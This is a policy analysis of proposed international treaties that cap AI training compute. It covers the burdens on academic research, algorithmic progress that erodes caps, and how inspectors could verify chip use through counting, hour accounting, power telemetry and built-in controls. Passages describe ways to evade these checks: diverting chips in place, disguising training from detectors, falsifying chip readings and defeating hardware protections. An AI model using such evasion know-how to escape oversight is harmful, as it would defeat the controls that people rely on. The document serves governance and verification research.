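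Hooker also notes that developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a count of training operations misses these gains. A fixed threshold applies equally to a DNA model, a weather model and a chatbot, though they could do very different kinds of harm. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, along with a broader index of risk.

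Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this. They defend training computation as a first filter that lets a regulator identify, cheaply and early, which models deserve a closer look, but they don't think it should determine by itself what a developer must do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Heim and others, takes a similar position.

That is a good defence of the AI Act, where crossing a threshold leads to further duties, but a much weaker defence of a treaty that makes work above the threshold illegal. It is acceptable for a filter to pick out many harmless models if a closer review will clear them. Under a ban, only the few projects that obtain a carve-out get that review.

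The MIRI drafters already expect their cap to forbid some harmless work, so Hooker's examples of large but weak models don't refute their case. The examples do show that this drawback is real, because the cap would restrict specific, named models.

Capable small models are more troubling for the drafters because they add to the pressure to lower the cap or restrict research on better methods. Either change would increase the harm to science.

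### Unpublished work and forbidden topics

Inspection poses risks for researchers even when they get permission. Under the MIRI draft, a university in the monitored band would have to show its code and training data to officials before it began work. In a competitive field, the choice of data may be the most original part of the project. A leak could let another group publish first and could prevent the university from getting a patent, since most countries refuse to patent an invention that is already public.

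Confidential inspection reduces these risks. Under patent law, showing an invention to someone bound to secrecy doesn't normally make it public, and the draft provides for access logs and protection against copying. But the inspectors would represent the United States and China, which both have laboratories that compete with the ones under inspection. A scientist in a third country has no obvious way to prove that an idea in a rival's paper came from an inspector's notes.

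Clinical data is a harder problem than unpublished code. Patients may have agreed to let their hospital use their records for research, but not to let foreign officials examine them. The hospital might have to ask every patient for consent again, or remove so much detail that the model became less useful. Aguirre's remote governor, which has no access to the data, would avoid most of these problems.

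A deeper objection to banning research topics is that it restricts scientific freedom. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which China has ratified and the United States has signed but not ratified, requires governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects academic freedom, and the AI Act's preamble says the Act should respect freedom of science.

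The covenant allows the law to limit these rights for the general welfare, and governments already forbid some experiments on people. Most accepted limits, however, apply to what researchers do to people or animals, or with dangerous materials. The MIRI draft's restrictions on methods would also cover teaching and publication, so a lecturer could break the law by explaining an algorithm to a class.

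In the 1990s, the US government classed encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish source code. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The dispute left no binding precedent, but it suggests that an American ban on publishing AI methods would face a serious challenge in court.

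A research exemption can conflict with academic freedom, though people who want to protect science sometimes treat the two as the same cause. A purpose test gives whoever decides what counts as science a good deal of power over unpopular or unusual projects. An academic who mainly fears official interference might be better off with a high computing cap that applies regardless of purpose.

### What academics have and what they would lose

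How much a cap would hinder research depends first on how many chips researchers can use. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Only about a tenth had access to H100s, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower. The sample is small, and several universities have opened large clusters since. Still, the survey suggests that most academics are far from owning 16 H100s, the threshold for the MIRI draft's register.

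Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what a small laboratory can do, and showed that four chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 chips for three days. The run takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of what the MIRI draft would allow without notice. Miotti's treaty, which starts regulating at 10^21 FLOP, would cover it.

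A few projects on national machines are at the other end. In 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus, an open language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both versions on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. The table compares estimates of the operations for these models, made with the same rule of thumb, with two of the drafts.

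| Model | Approximate training | Under the MIRI draft | Under *A Narrow Path* (limits on runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, repeated on four chips | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP | free | free |
| Apertus 8B | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | needs approval | free |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | banned without a carve-out | free |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | banned without a carve-out | free |

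The MIRI draft would let anyone keep the existing versions of these models, but scientists could not train successors of the same size. Evo 2 is close to the imagined hospital model in scale, and its developers would have a fair claim to an exception for medicine or biology. The developers of Apertus would find it harder to claim one, because it is a general-purpose language model. Apertus is valuable because it is open to inspection and serves languages that companies neglect, but the draft lists neither as a ground for an exception.

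Four models are too few to show how common such projects are, and nobody appears to have counted what share of academic models falls into each band of the drafts. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, so universities probably train few of the largest. But lists of notable models leave out most academic work, and many papers don't report how many operations they used. A count of finished models would also miss projects that researchers never attempted because they lacked the chips.

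Universities reach the proposed limits on clusters sooner than the limits on training runs. Stanford's Marlowe has 248 H100s and Princeton has bought 300 for AI research. Both clusters would be subject to inspection under the MIRI draft and would need a licence under *A Narrow Path*, although most of the jobs they run are probably small. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, Marlowe would need about 47 days on a single run to reach 10^24 FLOP. One group rarely gets that much time on a shared machine, so the rules would mainly burden users who would never approach the cap.

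The heaviest burden would fall on national supercomputers. Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus, also runs simulations and produces forecasts for the national weather service. It has 10,752 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. That is just fast enough for *A Narrow Path* to prohibit it outright. The MIRI draft would let it run under continuous checks but require a shutdown if they could not give enough assurance. A weather service can't stop forecasting while inspectors settle a disagreement, so Switzerland would need an exemption or a second machine.

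Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much staff time and computing time these checks would take on a shared machine, or how long they would delay projects. The drafters offer no figure for universities, and neither do the critics. The burden could be modest if inspectors only had to watch for long jobs that use thousands of chips at once. It would be much greater if they had to approve each user's code, because a national centre may serve thousands of researchers who change their programs every week.

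## Can dangerous progress come from research below the cap?

A university could obey every limit on operations and chips and still weaken a treaty, because it publishes methods as well as models. Suppose the group that trains small language models finds a way to make equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. If a treaty limited only the size of training runs, the group could test the method on its own 16 chips and publish it. Anyone allowed to use 10^24 FLOP could then build a model that used to take 10^25. This is called leakage, the use of permitted research to build systems that a treaty is meant to prevent, and here it happens without anyone breaking the cap.

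*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways better methods undermine a cap. In inspected data centres, a run small enough to be legal might produce a dangerous model, so the cap has to come down. Outside those centres, small clusters become more useful to someone who wants to cheat. A 16-chip cluster needs two years to perform 10^24 operations, but with a method ten times as efficient, it would match the result of that run in about ten weeks.

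Leakage would also be very hard to undo. Barnett rates a failure of hardware monitoring as reversible, because states can repair the equipment or switch off the chips. But Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

The MIRI draft therefore pairs its cap with limits on research into more efficient training at any scale. Barnett, who also worked on that draft, argues that governments would probably need some such limits to hold AI back for more than a few months. Miotti's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not restrict it. Like Aguirre's plan, it relies on lowering the cap. Its third article recognises that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, partly because of discoveries as simple as new ways to prompt a model.

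Lowering the cap leaves researchers free to study what they like, but with less and less computing power. Restricting research allows the cap to stay at the same level for longer, but it makes some theoretical work and some very small experiments illegal. The choice depends a lot on how much progress small laboratories can make.

### Discoveries that needed few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett 2025), an earlier paper by the same researcher, examines how much a limit on computing would have hindered past work. It lists 36 innovations used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The innovations come from two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the original publication's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.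 Some publications gave too little detail for one figure or the other.

A limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Nine of them took almost no computation. Most of these nine were faster ways to compute the same result, which their inventors could check without training a whole model.

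The table gives four of Barnett's estimates. The last column applies the assumptions behind the MIRI draft, under which 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 9 minutes |
| Transformer | the basic design of most language models since 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
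| RMSNorm | keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention | computes a transformer's central step with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |

The original transformer experiments, including the versions its inventors trained for comparison, used 1/250 of the computation that the MIRI draft would allow in a single unrestricted run. Some innovations needed more hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips, used almost no computation, but its inventors tested it on machines with the combined speed of about 50 H100s, so an unregistered laboratory could not have repeated the test.

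The size limits in the MIRI draft would probably have ruled out fewer than half of the innovations. The draft lets 16 chips go unregistered, twice the number in Barnett's example. Barnett also counts the operations in all of a publication's experiments against the limit, whereas the draft applies its limit to each run (a large search for the best settings counts as one run). A group with 16 chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year in 50 legal runs. Researchers with limited computing power would also use it more sparingly, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments early.

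Other gaps in the data suggest the opposite, that progress may require more computing than the data show. Publications rarely report the failed experiments that came before a success, and confirming that a method still works in a large model may take far more computing than inventing it. The list also leaves out any methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept secret.

The computing used to develop new methods has also been growing. Barnett found that the operations used in these experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If both trends lasted until 2028, the median innovation would involve about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, far more than an unregistered laboratory could manage. But researchers had plentiful chips when these trends were measured, and they might have succeeded with less. Barnett thinks strict caps could push researchers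 towards methods that take little computing to develop and work well in small systems, which is the sort of progress a treaty would be meant to prevent.

Barnett's result suits MIRI because it supports the research limits in the institute's own draft. A University of Chicago group reached a similar view using a different method. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two sizes with and without particular techniques. Combining techniques that they expected to help at any size gave the same performance with up to 3.5 times less computation. Techniques meant for large models made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. They conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't stop all of it.

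### Gains that grow with scale

The most hopeful evidence for a treaty that limits only computing comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy.

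The gains were surprisingly small. Going from an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer, to a modern transformer with every tested improvement cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying together the gains from each improvement alone would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after Gundlach and colleagues allowed for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total reduction stayed below a factor of 100.

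The researchers then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

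Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing could substantially slow the search for better methods. A laboratory with a few chips may drop a method that looks useless in a small model without learning what it could do in a large one. On this view, a treaty that removed large clusters would also slow discovery, even if it banned no research topics.

However, "small" means far less compute in this study than in a treaty. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted trends start at 10^16 FLOP, about ten seconds of work for a single H100. The MIRI draft's free limit is a million times higher. It is almost as large as the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues find a 3,360-fold gain, so a laboratory below that limit could have had most of the benefit. The 3,360-fold figure is also a long extrapolation, and they warn that it is sensitive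 to how well the old LSTM design would have scaled.

A method can also be invented without the computing power needed to use it at scale. The transformer owes much of its value to large runs, yet its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, each far slower than today's. Sanderson and colleagues note that such methods often first appear in small experiments. A university could publish one without being able to exploit it, and the owner of a large hidden cluster could then use it at scale.

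The MIT results do suggest that past rates of progress overstate how fast progress would be under a cap. Companies measured those rates while their training runs were getting bigger, so some of the apparent gain came from scale. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examines a similar problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), which is about how fast AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. In his hypothetical example, a company's new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient as its old ones when it uses them in a larger run, but 2.5 times when it holds computation constant. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare each model with the one just before it.

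The correction for a treaty might need to be bigger than Davidson's, because a treaty would cut developers' runs from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. Methods they had tuned for the larger size would lose some of their value, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

### Threefold a year, sixfold or faster

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of the best-known rate. They compared 230 language models and found that the computation needed for a given performance fell to about a third of its previous level each year. The MIRI drafters use this figure. Ho and colleagues attribute about 20 percent of the total gain over nine years to the transformer (again on a logarithmic scale), while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gain in their own study to it.

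This disagreement matters for a treaty because, if progress consists of many small steps, officials can predict it and lower a cap on schedule. If most of it comes from a few new designs, several years of little progress could end with a sudden jump that the schedule didn't allow for.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the results of many tests on a single scale of ability and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, roughly twice the earlier estimate. Barnett's 2026 paper cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at sixtyfold, cutting the required computation a hundredfold would take a little over 13 months, so "a few months" seems pessimistic unless the dangerous amount of computation is already close to the cap.

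OpenAI has since published data that might point to faster progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then at a yearly rate of 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast.

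Loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so these figures do not mean that methods improved seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and scaled up. If that is right, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up and will not last. Two broader indexes of ability show no similar steepening, and METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

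The same data show a gap in the research on small clusters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

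Barnett's list and the MIT experiments cover only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Training after pretraining can also start from a published model, so a laboratory with 16 chips could try new methods on a system it could not have trained from scratch. This may be the easiest route for leakage, and researchers have studied it least.

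In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported that the training totals include reinforcement learning and were in many cases "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP.

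Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every model below 10^26 FLOP, with room for a tenfold increase. The MIRI cap is a hundred times lower than 10^26, but a run within it could match a 10^26 FLOP model by early 2031 if progress is threefold a year, or by mid-2029 if it is sixfold. Another user commenting on backslashN's post pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If they did, a treaty would have more time, but only about a year for each threefold difference at the slower rate.

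McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. Restrictions that rely on interviewing human researchers would then be much less effective, as Barnett's 2026 paper concedes. The MIRI draft would let a small group keep an existing model. The group could ask it to propose hundreds of training methods, then test them in tiny runs that no inspector would see.

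### How fast a cap would have to fall

To hold permitted ability constant, a treaty would have to lower its cap as quickly as methods improve. The time this takes follows from a short formula:

years = log(old cap ÷ new cap) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP is a 100-fold reduction, which takes 4.2 years if progress is threefold a year and 2.6 years if it is sixfold. The slowest rate in the table below is the 2.1-fold yearly progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023.

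| Years after the start | Cap at 2.1-fold progress | Cap at threefold progress | Cap at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| Reaches 10^22 after | 6.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

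By this reckoning, the cap in the MIRI draft is already out of date. The drafters compared 10^24 FLOP with the models of August 2025. Sixteen months later, keeping models at the same level of ability would require a cap of about 2.3 × 10^23 at threefold annual progress, or 9 × 10^22 at sixfold. Scher and colleagues expected models trained at the cap to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement took effect.

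A falling cap would soon prohibit some academic projects. Under the MIRI draft, a training run the size of Apertus 8B, the smaller of the two Swiss language models, would initially need approval. If progress is threefold a year, the cap would fall below a run of that size after about four months. Khandelwal and colleagues retrained a language model on four chips in 18 days, and a run of that size would become illegal after 5.8 years at the same rate, or 3.5 years at sixfold.

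The monitored band would disappear when the cap reached 10^22, unless the limit on free training fell too. The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to shrink, because the MIRI drafters rely on a 16-chip cluster needing two years to reach the cap. To keep that delay with threefold progress a year, the permitted cluster would have to shrink to a single H100 after two and a half years. With sixfold progress, it would reach that size in 19 months. A department that had bought two servers under the original rules would then have to register both and might have to move them to a secured centre.

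In theory, lowering the cap as methods improve doesn't reduce what researchers can do. If methods improve a hundredfold, a run of 10^22 FLOP produces the model that used to take 10^24, at a hundredth of the cost. A group that only wants a language model as good as today's would lose little under the lower cap.

Other groups would lose a lot if the cap fell. The rates come from language models, and methods for DNA or medical scans may improve more slowly. If the hospital's model still took 2 × 10^24 FLOP after the cap had fallen to 10^22, the project would need 200 times the cap instead of twice the cap. Researchers who must repeat an older experiment exactly can't switch to a more efficient method, because they are testing the old one. Safety researchers may want to compare small and large models trained in the same way, and a falling cap would rule out the large ones.

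If efficiency improves faster in large runs than in small ones, as the MIT results suggest, a treaty that lowered every limit to match progress at the frontier would be too strict on the smallest projects. Officials would ideally measure progress separately at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but none of the estimates above is precise enough for that.

A treaty also can't keep lowering the cap indefinitely. An H100 running continuously performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. Suppose 10^26 FLOP were enough to train a dangerous model today. If progress cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, a single chip could train an equivalent model in a year-long run after about seven years. At a factor of six, that would take four and a half years. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips. The 10^26 figure is an assumption, but a different one would mostly change the date.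 A treaty meant to last for decades needs progress itself to slow down, as the MIRI drafters argue, or it needs safety research to succeed first.

### Secrecy, approved methods and regular revision

A treaty could slow leakage without banning research by letting scientists work on efficient training but controlling what they publish. Barnett could catalogue the 36 innovations because their inventors had described them openly, which is also how developers in the United States and China came to use many of the same ones. A secrecy rule would have stopped the innovations from spreading this way.

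A rule against publishing dangerous discoveries would not stop a second group from making the same discovery, and discoveries that need little compute are the easiest to repeat. The treaty's own officials would still need to know about new methods to set the cap, so researchers would have to report them in confidence. The officials might then lower the limits for everyone without being able to explain why, and a university that lost its cluster would have to trust that they had a good reason.

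A proposal known as Plan A takes the opposite approach. As users in backslashN's discussion describe it, it would require developers to share their algorithmic advances publicly, relying on inspectors to watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. This would suit academics far better, and all governments would see the same evidence. But it works only while dangerous training needs a cluster that inspectors can find. backslashN took Anthropic's figures as a sign that this may soon change, and another user concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

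Restricting declared runs to approved methods is a more promising answer for universities. If these runs could use only the older methods on the MIRI draft's whitelist, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as capable in 2031 as in 2027, so the cap on declared runs would not have to fall when someone invented a better method. The hospital could keep its allowance as long as it used a whitelisted method.

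The list would not affect hidden clusters or unregistered ones whose owners file no reports, so the limits on those would still have to be lowered. Developers could also get around the list by using better data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claim that one improved dataset cut the compute needed tenfold, although most older collections of web text differ by less than threefold. Inspectors who approved only the training code would miss that kind of gain.

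That leaves regular revision, which nearly every draft includes in some form. The yearly conference under Miotti's treaty has no voting rule, and members would still have to negotiate an agreement to create the agency that would adjust the thresholds. Until that agency existed, one government that liked the existing cap might be able to block a reduction.

With yearly revisions and recent progress of sixfold a year, a run at the cap would also be equivalent by the end of the year to one six times as large at the start. Revising the cap every two months, close to what Heim and Koessler suggest, would hold the growth between revisions to about 35 percent, or 20 percent if progress is threefold a year. But no university can plan a three-year project or buy a cluster if the cap changes that often. A schedule fixed in advance, with an emergency power for sudden jumps, would be easier to plan around.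 A treaty could also let an approved project finish under the limits that applied when it began, but a long project could then keep using an amount of compute that officials had come to consider unsafe.

Some companies are considering a limit on results instead of operations, which would not have to fall as training methods became more efficient. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. A more efficient method would only bring a developer to the limit sooner. Most university models predict text far less well than the strongest commercial ones, so a limit near the frontier would not affect them, however much computation their training had used.

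Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf and notes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Loss scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens, which makes rival laboratories' models hard to compare. An inspector can count chips without access to the model, but checking a loss limit would require that access and a test text the developer had never used for training.

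## Can registered chips be kept to permitted work?

Inspectors can count the chips in a building without seeing any model, but the count does not show what the chips are computing. Using permitted chips for prohibited training is called diversion, and a university, or someone with an account on its machine, could do it without moving any chips. Someone could also move chips from a declared facility to a site inspectors don't know about, and some chips might never have been registered.

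Inspectors know where the chips are in a declared facility and can demand access to them, but they first have to find any chips held elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty to manage the work inside declared facilities. They think the search for chips outside them will fail first, as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

### Counting chips and watching the doors

The simplest checks need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could have a chip registry and inspectors counting chips within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre within two years. Data centres already have security cameras, but letting foreign inspectors install their own would be new.

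Inspectors could check a large machine by reading a random sample of its serial numbers. If someone had removed 100 of the 10,752 chips from Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, inspectors who checked 300 positions at random would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one gap. Cameras would cover the time between visits and could also show whether anyone had altered a chip or rewired the connections between machines.

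These methods deal fairly well with chips that leave the building, but they do little about diversion in place.

### Accounting for the hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the checks on use into two tasks. Inspectors must first confirm that the declared work took place, and then that the chips had no time left for anything else.

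Inspectors could check declared work by rerunning parts of it. The owner would keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Inspectors would pick a stretch of training at random, repeat it on their own computers and see whether they got roughly the same result. They would need further tests to catch an owner who faked records of training that never happened. They would also need a cluster that both sides trusted, because the owner would be handing over its code and data.

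To find out whether any time is left over, inspectors can compare the declared work with the hours the chips were running:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (full-speed operations per chip-hour × share of full speed achieved)

It is hard to verify that registered chips do only permitted work, because the number of operations they perform in an hour varies widely. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use anything from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its capacity, depending on the program. Suppose a university runs 64 H100s for 30 days, or 46,080 chip-hours. At half their rated speed with 8-bit numbers, as the MIRI drafters assume, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. If the researchers' programs reached only a quarter of the rated speed, the university would declare 8.2 × 10^22 operations, and inspectors who assumed the higher speed could account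 for only half the chip-hours. The other half would have been enough for a secret run eight times the size of the largest that the MIRI draft allows without notice.

The researchers in this example have only written slow code. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a realistic estimate of the achievable speed, or help owners reach the speed the inspectors assume. A company that runs a few very large jobs could probably do this, but a university computing centre would have to do it for hundreds of programs, many of which students wrote for one paper and will never run again.

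Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they wanted to leave smaller work alone. The MIRI draft would apply similar checks to anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown that the methods would work at that size for a reasonable cost, though the drafters' plan to move small clusters into large centres would help.

### What a chip's power use reveals

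Inspectors might learn a good deal without seeing any code, because a chip's power use follows a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs a finished one. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a program to recognise which runs were AI training. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time.

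Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest unfamiliar cases, which included training that the researchers had disguised. The method also works only if the chip's owner can't falsify the readings, and current chips don't guarantee that. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on checks of this sort, but the paper reports both problems.

A separate sensor avoids having to trust the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested an external probe on a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. The probe's readings distinguished training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The researchers then disguised training in four ways, and an improved detector caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November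 2026) also uses measurements from an H200, to compare a chip's activity with what its owner has declared.

One meter for an entire building would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests single-meter detection on simulated power data and discusses other loads that resemble training. In the simulation, one large job dominates the building while smaller ones run in the background. That may describe an AI company's data centre, but many university machines have no dominant job.

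These experiments are encouraging for researchers with confidential data, since neither the readings nor the probe reveals a model or its training records. But the evidence so far comes from small tests and simulations. Barnett judged in August 2026 that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it could withstand an attack by a government.

### Why shared university machines are harder

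Any sign of training is suspicious in a data centre that only runs finished models, but training may be most of what a university's chips are for. Under the MIRI draft, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval even on registered chips, and the university might have permission for several larger ones. A sensor that detects training would therefore keep going off during permitted work. Inspectors would need to know how long each run lasted, how many chips it used, and whether two runs a week apart were parts of the same one.

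A second difficulty is that simulations may be mistaken for training. Rahman and Tajdari included some scientific computing in their tests, and their program wrongly labelled about 3 percent of all non-training work as training. At that rate, a national machine running 1,000 such jobs a week would produce around 30 false alarms, and a researcher might have to explain each job to inspectors. Inspectors could avoid many of these alarms by ignoring short or small jobs, but they would still need to check the biggest simulations.

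Baker and colleagues list several ways to handle non-AI work. A university could move simulations to ordinary processors that are poor at training AI. Inspectors could classify a program as harmless by examining its code or how it moves data. If the work isn't secret, the owner could show inspectors everything. This last option would suit universities better than companies or armies, because many scientific programs are already public, and a weather service has little reason to hide its forecasting code.

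The MIRI draft would also let its technical body restrict how chips operate. One possible restriction is on number formats. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, so a machine without the lower-precision formats used for AI could still do much of its physics while being very slow at AI. That would solve the problem for a centre that only runs simulations, but a centre that also does AI work would have to give up that work or divide the machine in two.

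Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The chips could still run finished language models, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. This is one of the most practical ideas for large commercial data centres because operators could do it with slightly modified networking equipment and inspectors would not need to see any code.

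Restricting chips to slow links between groups suits universities badly, whether they use small clusters or national supercomputers. A cluster of 64 chips would fit inside one group, so the restriction would not slow it, and the cluster could still reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in six months. On a national supercomputer, the slow links would hold back large simulations, which often need to exchange data quickly across the whole machine.

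The strongest argument for still allowing mixed machines is that their operators know their users. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a customer who hides training from the owner of the chips and an owner who hides it from a regulator. A university's computing staff already record who submits each job and how long it runs, and could probably catch a student or outside partner who used thousands of hours without a good reason. If the university or its government were helping to hide the training, those records would be of little use, and foreign inspectors would have to rely on their own sensors.

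### Controls built into the chips

If chips could themselves report or block prohibited work, a university might not need resident inspectors. In principle, a chip could sign an unforgeable record of each job, or stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Baker and colleagues think such built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because every other method relies on inferring a chip's work from outside.

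Present chips are not secure enough to be reliably kept to permitted work. Baker and colleagues found several cases of lone researchers with small budgets defeating leading companies' protections. Owners often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a treaty might have to require new chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and few departments could afford even their own share.

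A quicker approach is to put a separate security processor next to each existing chip and seal both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers might develop one version in a year or two and take another year to install it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on controls within chips, and they still expected the best versions to take two to five years.

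Checks that rely on people are available sooner. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and interviews relatively simple, although neither is certain to work. They note that a large AI project usually employs hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. But a secret run on 64 chips might need only two or three people. However, universities have a steady turnover of students and visitors, and it's hard to keep a shared machine busy for six months without other users asking why their jobs are waiting.

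### When the checks fail

Where these checks give too little assurance, the MIRI draft relies on the shutdown rule in its Article VII. Shutdown is the only method nobody doubts, because a chip without power can't train anything. Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their confidence about declared facilities on it, because the operator can cut the power from a single point once all the chips are in a known building.

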